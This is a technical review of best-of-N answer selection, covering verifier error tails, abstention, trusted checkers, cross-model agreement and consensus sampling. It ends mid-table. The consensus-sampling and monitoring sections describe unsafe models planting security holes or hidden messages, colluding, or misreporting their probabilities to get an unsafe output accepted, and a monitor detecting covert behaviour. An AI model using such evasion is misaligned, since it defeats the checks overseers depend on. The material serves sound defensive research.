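A set of eight candidates rarely includes one from the faulty top 1% of scores, but a set of 256 almost always does. If a higher score never meant a lower chance of being right, accuracy would never fall as more candidates were drawn. Gui and colleagues prove that the accuracy curve can't have more turns than Q does. But Q can have more turns than the curve, so a curve that rises all the way to 64 candidates doesn't rule out a fault in the top 0.1% of scores, which would start to matter at around 1,000 candidates.

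Gui and colleagues treat a score as the candidate's true quality plus a random error, and show that whether the highest scores are reliable depends on how often very large errors occur. The example below assumes that right candidates have a quality of 1 and wrong ones 0, and that 30% are right. The table shows the chance that a candidate with a given score is right under three error distributions: the normal (the bell curve), the Laplace, which has exponential tails, and the Student with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

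| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 57% |
| 4 | 93% | 54% | 52% |
| 6 | 99% | 54% | 45% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 54% | 34% |

A wrong candidate needs an error of 6 to score 6, while a right one needs an error of 5. With normal errors, an error of 6 is hundreds of times rarer than one of 5, so a candidate that scores 6 is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information about whether the candidate is right. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 is nearly as common as one of 19, so a score of 20 mostly indicates a huge error.

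The winning score rises as the pool grows, so the effect on accuracy depends on the tails of the verifier's error distribution. Accuracy keeps improving if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if they have exponential tails, and eventually falls back to that of a random pick, here 30%, if they have heavy tails. With heavy tails, using a verifier whose scores are more closely tied to quality only delays the decline.

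These results assume that the verifier's errors have the same distribution for right and wrong candidates. If the errors are larger for wrong candidates, even normally distributed errors can push accuracy below that of a random pick. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, this happened with a verifier that still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the turn comes in that case. They assume that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with means μ and standard deviations σ. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

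N = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

With means 3 apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, this comes to 90 candidates. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, it comes to about 66 million, more than any system will draw. A modest difference in spread therefore determines whether the problem matters in practice, so anyone using a verifier would need to estimate that spread quite precisely.

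*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified model of a judge. When the judge's preferences are far enough from the true ones, the error grows once the number of samples passes an optimum.

### How often does accuracy fall in practice?

In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues saw results get worse beyond 400 candidates. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to find incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly. The first 100 candidates gave most of the benefit.

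More recent verifiers seem to hold up better, at least in pools of moderate size. Gui and colleagues examined a public collection with 32 answers per question, covering 13 reward models and five sets of tasks. In six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task set, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks.

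Only one combination clearly improved and then got worse as more candidates were drawn. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 points by 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). Three other reward models, including the very large Nemotron-340B, were 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than a random pick at 32 candidates. They did worse than random from the start, so using their scores did harm even with few candidates.

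The same researchers ran a controlled test with 256 answers per problem from a Qwen model. None of four reward models showed a clear decline in accuracy on MATH-500 or GSM8K when they received both the question and the answer. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, received the MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at four candidates and fell 6.0 points by 256.

The unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of the verifier's failure. When the researchers kept the usual conversation format and masked only the question, the decline was 0.8 points and not significant. This suggests checking the format of a verifier's input before blaming its judgment.

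Drawing more candidates can also lower accuracy on math and other reasoning tasks. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with a small reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K also declined with two other small reward models. The weaker verifiers and larger pools probably both help explain why these results differ from those of Gui and colleagues.

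Some of these failures may be due to formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and missing the required final line. An accuracy of 11.5% on MATH-500 is low even for a small model, and the larger Llama-3-8B solves MATH problems on an average of 27% of attempts. The grader may therefore be marking some right answers wrong because of their format. Scoring badly formatted answers highly is still a fault in the reward model, but it is easier to fix than scoring bad reasoning highly.

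Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some problems falls. Yano and colleagues used answers published by Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. When an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model selected the answers, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the cases that the researchers identified as declining.

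That fall is partly a result of the method. A draw of 8,192 answers from a fixed set of 10,000 will include the highest-scoring answer more than half the time, so if that answer is wrong, the selected answer will be wrong in most draws for that problem. Studying only cases that declined also guarantees a decline.

Right answers scored higher on average than wrong ones but varied less in 71% of cases, the condition under which the normal-distribution theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall. Yet overall accuracy kept rising, perhaps because much of the variation in wrong answers' scores was at the low end. On GSM8K, wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones with all six reward models, and an answer with a very low score is never selected. The standard deviation alone is therefore a poor predictor of a decline.

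### Capping the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of candidates so that drawing stops before the decline starts. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled questions to check whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average and, if so, to choose a maximum number of candidates. They then tested this cap on the other half. In the six combinations with faulty top scores, the cap gained 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates. Across all 65 combinations, it gained only 0.85 points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68), because most reward models didn't need a cap.

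How often a verifier ranks a right answer above a wrong one is a much more familiar measurement than the new measure of top scores. It predicted about as well where a cap would help, and it would have found nearly the same problem cases. Anyone who already has labelled answers can start with it.

Without labels, a system has to guess which answers are right. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores drawn so far and assume the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. They stop drawing candidates once the estimated turning point has passed. With the Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 candidates, this saved 28% of the candidates and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%. It prevented only part of the decline. On the declining cases, accuracy was 8.6% instead of 4.9%, still well below the 15.7% available by stopping at 32 candidates.

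### Softer selection

Another approach is to keep a large pool but rely less on the top score. If several of the highest-ranked candidates vote, as Cobbe and colleagues had them do, one wrong answer with an extreme score can't win alone. A score-weighted vote has a similar effect. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) tested this on AIME 2024 with two small Qwen-based models, one writing short reasoning and the other long. With eight or more candidates, the weighted vote generally beat both best-of-N and majority voting, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

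A system can also pick an answer at random, giving higher-ranked answers a better chance. Gui and colleagues found that a rule of this type performed almost the same as their cap. The random rule gained 9.2 points in the six faulty combinations and 0.68 points overall.

In theory, the case for softer selection depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N is close to optimal for win rate (how often the selected answer beats a competing one) but not for average reward. Accuracy is an average reward, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so best-of-N should leave room for improvement on problems with definite answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites one alternative, a form of rejection sampling that helped where best-of-N stopped improving with more candidates.

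### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues lower the scores of candidates that look unlike the generator's usual answers, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable there. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so its prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

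adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs example answers but no labels, and the extra scoring takes about as much compute as running the reward model again.

The penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. The reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best pool size, so the penalty helped more than even the best cap on the number of candidates would have. The network was trained only on GSM8K answers, but it also helped on MATH-500 (10.1%) and BigBench-Hard (11.0%).

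The penalty alone, without the reward model, worked even better on those two sets, with 11.9% and 22.1%. The system then simply chooses the most ordinary-looking answer, much as a vote does. The main comparison doesn't include a majority vote, so it's unclear whether the new network is worth adding when answers can be counted. A penalty on unfamiliar answers could also reject a right answer that uses a rare method, and right answers may well be rare on hard problems.

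### Planning the budget from a labelled pilot

Choosing N is only one of the decisions that affect accuracy. The same money could pay for a stronger generator, a second model or more verifier calls. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes these choices together. It works as follows:

1. Draw a pilot sample, typically 32 candidates per problem, and label each one right or wrong.
2. Estimate how difficulty varies between problems, how often the generators fail on the same ones, and how often the verifier errs.
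3. Use the success formula to predict the accuracy of each affordable combination of generators, candidates and verifier settings.
4. Choose the combination with the highest prediction.

On problems outside the pilot, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best allocation in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

A test on software issues shows why fixed rules fail. A language model acted as the verifier and scored each patch, and the system had to choose the minimum score to accept. With only one patch, requiring a score of 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no verifier for one patch, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. It averaged 0.33 points below the best possible choice, compared with 2.62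 for the fixed threshold.

Some of the other comparisons make the method look better than it should. Always using the strongest model lost 12 points on MATH, but mainly because the smallest budgets were too small for even one attempt by that model, so the rule returned nothing. A person following that rule would presumably switch to a cheaper model. The 0.02 to 0.8 range also depends on using a suitable version of SPLIT for each setting. On the software issues, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold. A version that automatically chose between the two models of the verifier lost 0.56 points.

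The plans can be good even when the predictions are poor, because the planner only has to rank the options correctly. On programming-contest problems, the largest errors in predicted success averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points depending on the budget, but most of the error was common to all the options, and the chosen plan lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

The method is less reliable when a system returns the top-scoring candidate. On the software issues, SPLIT's forecasts for that rule were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for extending a curve fitted to the pilot. A pilot of 32 candidates per problem contains few extreme scores, so it provides little information about a pool of 1,000. For large best-of-N pools, it is probably safer to label some of the winners at the intended N and check that they are right more often than the winners of smaller pools.

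## When should the system return no answer?

A selector can abstain instead of returning its best candidate, and whether it should depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and no answer earns nothing. An answer with probability q of being right is then worth q − c(1 − q) points on average, so the system should answer only if q is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when the penalty is one point and 80% when it is four. On a benchmark that gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

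*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of returning no answer to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for balancing errors against refusals to classify.

### How much accuracy does abstaining buy?

A system that abstains has two results to report, the share of problems it answers and its error rate on those. Raising the bar usually lowers both. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same share answered, since a method can look more accurate just by answering fewer problems. (Papers on abstention call this share "coverage", which has nothing to do with whether a pool contains a right candidate.)

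*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance of releasing a wrong answer from the error rate among released answers. If a system answers 10 of 100 problems and gets three wrong, it releases a wrong answer on only 3% of problems, but 30% of the answers people receive are wrong. A promise to keep the first figure under 5% would therefore give people little assurance that the answers they receive are correct.

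*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to control the error rate among the answers a system returns. For each possible threshold on a confidence score, the method uses labelled questions to calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answers that pass. The system then uses the most permissive threshold whose limit is below the target. Low targets require many labelled questions. If 100 answers pass a threshold and all are correct, the upper limit at 95% confidence is still almost 3%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 answers with no errors.

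Abstaining requires a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model's own confidence often does this badly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested abstaining on the least certain fifth of answers that models gave with at least 95% confidence. Accuracy rose by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. The largest gain was from 73.8% to 79.3%, which still left about a fifth of the remaining answers wrong.

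### Passing the middle to a trusted checker

A doubtful answer can still be useful if somebody can check it. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study systems with two verifiers. The first takes few resources to run and scores every candidate. The second, such as a human expert, is trusted but takes more resources. They assume that the first verifier's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of candidates scored 0.7 are right. The best policy then rejects candidates that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the trusted verifier.

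The thresholds come from comparing expected losses. Suppose checking a candidate incurs a loss of 1, accepting a wrong one a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one a loss of 4. For a candidate with score w, the expected loss is 10(1 − w) from accepting and 4w from rejecting. Accepting therefore has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.9, rejecting when it is below 0.25, and checking in between. If checking incurred a loss of 3, it would never be worthwhile, because either accepting or rejecting would always have a lower expected loss.

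A verifier needs to distinguish between candidates as well as be calibrated. If 60% of candidates are right, a verifier that scores every candidate 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no reason to treat any candidate differently from the others. A calibrated verifier saves work when its scores are near 0 or 1.

Since nobody knows in advance whether scores are calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it runs. When the trusted checker finds a wrong candidate, the upper threshold rises if the candidate scored above it and falls slightly if not. When the checker finds a right candidate, the lower threshold falls if the candidate scored below it and rises slightly if not. The algorithm also sends a small random sample of its confident decisions to the checker. Without these spot checks, an upper threshold that was too low could let wrong candidates through indefinitely.

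On small Sudoku puzzles, where the verifiers judged one digit at a time, using the trusted checker at every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the weaker verifier alone solved 33.6%. The algorithm avoided fewer checks on the hardest MATH problems, where it solved 60% with 2 checks per problem, while always using the trusted checker solved 63.5% with 2.8.

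The algorithm's main error target limits the false positive rate, so precision can still be low. One of the experiments set this target at 15%. If 20% of candidates are right and the algorithm accepts 15% of the wrong ones, at least 37.5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

The guarantee is also loose on short runs. After 500 wrong candidates, with spot checks on 10% of confident decisions, the formula allows the false positive rate to exceed its target by more than 40 percentage points at 95% confidence. The allowed excess falls below 5 points only after tens of thousands of wrong candidates.

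In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) found overshoots of this size. With a target of 20%, the algorithm accepted 26% to 84% of wrong candidates in eight tests with small verifiers. Their own version sends each candidate to one of two verifiers and combines that verifier's score with the share of other candidates that gave the same answer. It accepted 14% to 20% of wrong candidates and used the trusted checker on 15% to 25% of all candidates.

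On MATH, the small verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so agreement between candidates probably helped a lot. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of having two verifiers. On two of the four question sets, the trusted checker was itself a language model, GPT-4o.

### Agreement as a confidence signal

The share of models that give the same answer can serve as a confidence score without any verifier. Liu measured how well this works for four models from different companies:

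| Benchmark | Accuracy, answering everything | Share answered if all four agree | Accuracy | Share answered if at least three agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 31.3% | 69.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 55.9% |

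Agreement predicted correct answers very well in mathematics, although the perfect AIME scores cover only 10 and 15 problems. On GPQA, all four models agreed on 26 questions. Correcting the two grading mistakes mentioned earlier would raise their accuracy on those questions to about 85%. The other four errors are real, and requiring more agreement can't remove them because the models were already unanimous.

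Liu ran four models' programs on shared test inputs and compared the outputs, because programs that do the same thing rarely match word for word. The outputs matched on 147 of 164 Python tasks, and 95.2% of those passed a separate set of tests. When the outputs differed, 52.9% passed.

When models disagree, a system can also ask more models instead of returning no answer. Liu asked two models first and asked all four only if those two disagreed. On all five benchmarks, this was as accurate as always asking all four. It took an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA.

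Agreement among repeated attempts by one model is also a usable signal. In *NoisyCoconut* (2026), error rates were typically 40% to 70% when few of a model's reasoning paths agreed, and generally below 15% when all of them did. Liu found that this signal can be better calibrated than a mixed panel's, although the single model's answers are less accurate. Mixed panels had their largest lead in accuracy on AIME 2024, but their agreement was worse there at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap was 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which could be noise with only 30 problems.

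A less accurate panel can have the better signal for when to answer. Suppose one model attempts ten problems several times each, and its attempts all agree on four right answers and split on six wrong ones. Agreement perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but the model is right only 40% of the time. A mixed panel gets seven problems right but is unanimous on just three of them, and it splits on the rest. A system that has to answer every problem should use the mixed panel. A system that answers only when the attempts agree would get four right answers from the single model and three from the panel.

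A single model may give the same wrong answer every time. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models' answers expose such errors. They compared ten answers from one small model with two answers from each of five small models, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On all ten sets of tasks, comparing answers across models separated right answers from wrong ones better, on average, than comparing answers from one model. It helped most where a model was very consistent. Among the most consistent 5% of cases, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right ones did.

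This fits with Liu's result because Hamidieh and colleagues judged the same model's answers throughout and changed only the confidence score, whereas Liu's two kinds of panel returned different answers. If a system already has an answer from one model, checking it against other models is probably the better test.

The gains in accuracy were modest, though. When systems abstained on the least certain fifth of questions, accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, was 69.2% with the cross-model score and 66.2% with one model's own consistency. The cross-model score did worse by 0.6 points on GSM8K and by 2.0 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Disagreement is also a weak sign of error in tasks such as summarising, where many different answers are valid.

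The second model can check an answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, recorded the probability a second model gave to each word of the first model's answer. On MMLU, this scored 0.73 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On TriviaQA, the first model's own probabilities sometimes did better. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

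### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling also compares the probabilities that models assign to an output, but Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*) designed it to catch dangers that nobody can find by inspecting the output, rather than mistakes. For example, a long program may contain a security hole that its author planted, or an ordinary-looking picture may carry a secret message. A verifier that judges content can't detect these, so the method checks only whether several models could plausibly have produced the same output.

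The user supplies k models and a number s, on the assumption that at least s of them are safe. Nobody needs to know which ones. The method runs for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would write exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return the output with that probability.
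4. Otherwise, start another round. After R rounds without a result, abstain.

For example, with three models and s = 2, suppose one model gives an output a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it 0.001 each. The two smallest probabilities average 0.001 and all three average 0.167, so the method accepts the output about 0.6% of the time (0.001/0.167). For an output with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the averages are 0.15 and 0.167, so the method accepts it 90% of the time. The method usually rejects the first output, even if it is excellent, because only one model would normally write it and that model could be the unsafe one.

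The guarantee follows from a short calculation. In any round, the chance of drawing a given output is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest. Whatever the unsafe models do, this can't exceed the average over the safe ones. Adding up all the unsafe outputs over R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

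Suppose R is 10 and two of three models each produce an unsafe output once in a million attempts. The system will then produce an unsafe output at most ten times in a million, even if the third model is always unsafe. Picking a model at random would give an unsafe output about a third of the time. This limit on the system's risk holds for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" beforehand.

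The price is abstention, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z is the average of the s smallest probabilities, added up over every possible output. In this example there are only four:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D (unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

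Z is 0.45, so the system abstains 55% of the time with one round, 5% with five and 0.3% with ten. It never returns D.

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 prompts with the image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. The system never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four rounds. This is a favourable test because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so gave every picture the same probability. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the unsafe rate extends up to 12%.

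### What the guarantee depends on

The limit on risk is useful only if safe models almost never produce the fault. That may be true of planted messages, but not of ordinary mistakes. If "unsafe" means "wrong" and the two best models are wrong 20% of the time, five rounds give a limit of 100%. Weaknesses that most of the models share are also a problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) work on many models at once. The limit also applies to each prompt separately, so the total risk grows with use.

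The safe models must also overlap, meaning they give similar probabilities to the same exact text. Short answers such as yes or no can easily do this, but long reasoning traces usually can't, because each choice of wording splits the probability further. Suppose two models reason identically, but whenever they choose between two equivalent phrasings, one model picks the first phrasing 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible text, added up over all texts. It is 80% after one such choice, 53% after ten, about 4% after 100, and less than one in a billion after 1,000. If a third model never writes anything the other two would write, Z is half the overlap, so the system would almost always abstain on long traces.

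Real models may overlap more than this, because a text that begins with one convention tends to follow it throughout. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which long outputs overlapped very little, even between models trained in the same way.

A system could apply the method to final answers alone, which overlap much more than answers with their reasoning included. But the probability of a final answer is the total probability of all the reasoning that could lead to it, and models don't output this total. Estimating it would take many attempts from each model, which is close to voting. The guarantee would also cover only the answer, not the reasoning that comes with it.

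Kalai and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the models overlap. For example, a small trusted model could write every output, while large models only supply short hints or reject bad outputs at the end. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. The system then abstains much less, but the limit on risk grows by the same factor, about a thousand for L = 10.

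Finally, the system needs each model's probability for text that other models wrote, so it can't use models that don't reveal their probabilities. These probabilities must also be accurate. Suppose a model always writes the same unsafe output but reports a probability of 0.001 for it, the same probability that the other two models give it. The acceptance probability is then 1, so the system returns the output whenever it picks that model. Operators can prevent this by running the models themselves and drawing each word directly from the probabilities.

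### Can a system avoid abstaining?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always returns an output. Its first R rounds are the same as its predecessor's. If they produce no result, the method takes the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these outputs, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave that output, then returns the one with the largest total.

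With three models and s = 2, that total is the highest probability any model gave. If R is 2 and the system has drawn and rejected both outputs from the earlier example, it returns the one the models gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.001, which consensus sampling would accept only 0.6% of the time.

The successor's limit on risk has an extra term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

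Here ρ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe output, and (1 − Z)^R is the old abstention rate, which is small only if the safe models overlap enough. The paper calls the extra term negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. But if Z is one in ten billion, as it could be for a long trace, it takes about 46 billion rounds to bring (1 − Z)^R down to 1%, and the first term grows with every round. The successor therefore assumes substantial overlap, in which case consensus sampling would rarely abstain anyway. It also assumes most of the models are safe.

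Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that always answers will return some output at least 1/Z times as often as some group of s models would on average, and that group may be the safe one. If Z is 0.001, the rule returns that output at least 1,000 times as often as the group would.

The successor's experiments report a "safe rate" of 82.9%, compared with 20.4% for consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of all attempts that ended in an output from a safe model, so it counts every abstention as a failure. Separating abstentions from outputs by unsafe models gives a different picture:

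| Setting | Consensus sampling, safe model | Consensus sampling, abstained | Consensus sampling, unsafe model | Successor, safe model | Successor, unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The successor returned many more outputs from safe models, but it also returned more from unsafe models, about twice as many in the first and last settings. It may suit a user who needs an answer every time and can tolerate some unsafe answers. Where outputs may contain the hidden faults that consensus sampling was designed to stop, the extra unsafe outputs could matter more than the extra answers.

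The source of an output is also a poor measure of its safety, since an unsafe model can write something harmless. Consensus sampling therefore accepts an unsafe model's output when the other models would plausibly have written it too. The researchers simulated the unsafe models in these experiments by altering the safe models' probabilities, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real system would return something dangerous.

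## Do diverse reasoning paths make selection easier to monitor?

A monitor is a person or model that works separately from the selector and reads the candidates' reasoning traces and the selector's decision. It can catch a mistake after the system returns an answer but before anyone relies on it. If the pool contains eight traces that follow different reasoning paths, the monitor can compare them, but it has eight traces to read instead of one.

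Nobody seems to have measured how the number of bad selections a monitor catches changes with the diversity of the candidates. The closest experiment, in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), trained Qwen3.5-27B to write eight parallel streams of internal reasoning. A monitor read the reasoning and tried to identify which of six kinds of covert behaviour the model was engaged in. It was right 44% of the time (95% interval 30% to 58%), compared with 26% (14% to 38%) for the original model. The intervals overlap. The streams also weren't much like independent candidates, because they had assigned roles and could read one another. Training on conversations from frontier models may also have made the reasoning more explicit, regardless of the number of streams.

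All the other evidence is indirect. It concerns whether disagreement between candidates is a sign of a wrong selection, whether comparing traces helps locate errors, and whether traces reflect the process that produced the answers.

### Different words, methods or models

Two candidates can differ in wording, method, or which model wrote them. A monitor learns very little from differences in wording. For example, if one trace subtracts three eggs and then four, and another takes away three and four together, a misreading of the question would probably affect both.

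Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* that ordinary sampling mostly varies the wording of answers. They drew 100 answers per problem and kept 25. When they kept the most probable answers, the set included a right one for 92% of problems. When they picked answers from clusters with different meanings, this rose to 95%. The gain is modest and concerns coverage, not monitoring. The clusters are based on a small model's measure of similarity in meaning, so two answers in different clusters may still use the same method.

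Finding out whether methods differ requires reading the traces. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor that looks for whatever its prompt describes. One task was to judge whether a trace used a named method, such as Euler's theorem for reducing exponents. The monitor scored 65.5 out of 100 on the product of its true positive and true negative rates, which is equivalent to about 81% on each if the two are equal. Qwen3.8-Flash, a much larger general model, scored 65.6, and DeepSeek-v4 scored only 30.8. A good monitor can sort candidates by method, but it will get roughly one in five wrong.

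The source model is the easiest difference to record. It's also the one people rely on most often, because they assume that models from different families make different mistakes.

### Does disagreement flag wrong selections?

Disagreement is a useful warning, as the results on abstaining showed, but a monitor that relies on it gets no alarm when the models share an error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this happens when two models judge the same true-or-false claims. They call it a false agreement when both models accept a false claim. If the models accept shares e₁ and e₂ of the false claims, and rho is the correlation between their errors, then

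false agreement = e₁e₂ + rho × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors (rho) is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering rho to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, with rho still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

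Gorbett and colleagues measured the two values of rho among 15 open models, averaging 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They obtained the verdicts with probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. The actual rates of false agreement were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families made no consistent difference.

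For two models with the same error rate e, the formula also gives the share of one model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing, which is (1 − e)(1 − rho). In the example, that share is 51% for the pair with a rho of 0.36 and 59% for the pair with a rho of 0.26, so even the more diverse pair misses about four errors in ten. Disagreement should expose more errors when answers are open-ended, because wrong answers then tend to differ from each other.

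A monitor can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look like correct ones. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions made up 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, so a monitor using this test would miss the rest.

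Gorbett and Jana are more optimistic about mixing model families. In their experiments, the probability a second model assigned to an answer flagged errors about as well when the two models were similarly accurate as when the second was much stronger. They conclude that differences in architecture matter more than strength on MMLU. One of their comparisons suggests some caution, because the checker from the same family did slightly better. When Llama-1B wrote the answers, a larger Llama scored 0.82 at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a Qwen model of similar size scored 0.79.

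Agreement between different methods doesn't prove an answer correct either. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) took simulated students' wrong answers to school mathematics problems and had Claude Sonnet 4 write twelve flawed solutions leading to each. They discarded solutions that were unrealistic or didn't lead to the wrong answer, then merged those based on the same misconception. Some wrong answers still had several solutions, each based on a different misconception. Because the model wrote these solutions on request, they show that different errors can lead to the same answer, but not that this is common in real pools.

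Two agents can also choose the same answer for different reasons, and one may have much better support for it than the other. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) therefore compares two agents' reasoning before selecting an answer, even when their answers match.

When a disagreement flags a selection for review, it matters who resolves it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways for people to work with an AI system. In one, a person makes a choice, sees the AI's advice, and can change the choice. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. In the other, the person and the AI choose independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This method was more accurate overall, although the second person sometimes confirmed a wrong AI answer. A flagged selection should therefore probably go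 to someone who hasn't already committed to an answer.

### Can comparing traces locate the fault?

A second reasoning trace can reveal an error that isn't visible in the first alone. In a GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The first trace below is a real one by LLaMA-2-7B, an older model, taken from *Detection Is Not Enough*. The other two are sound solutions for comparison.

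| Step | Faulty trace | Sound trace | Sound trace, different method |
|---|---|---|---|
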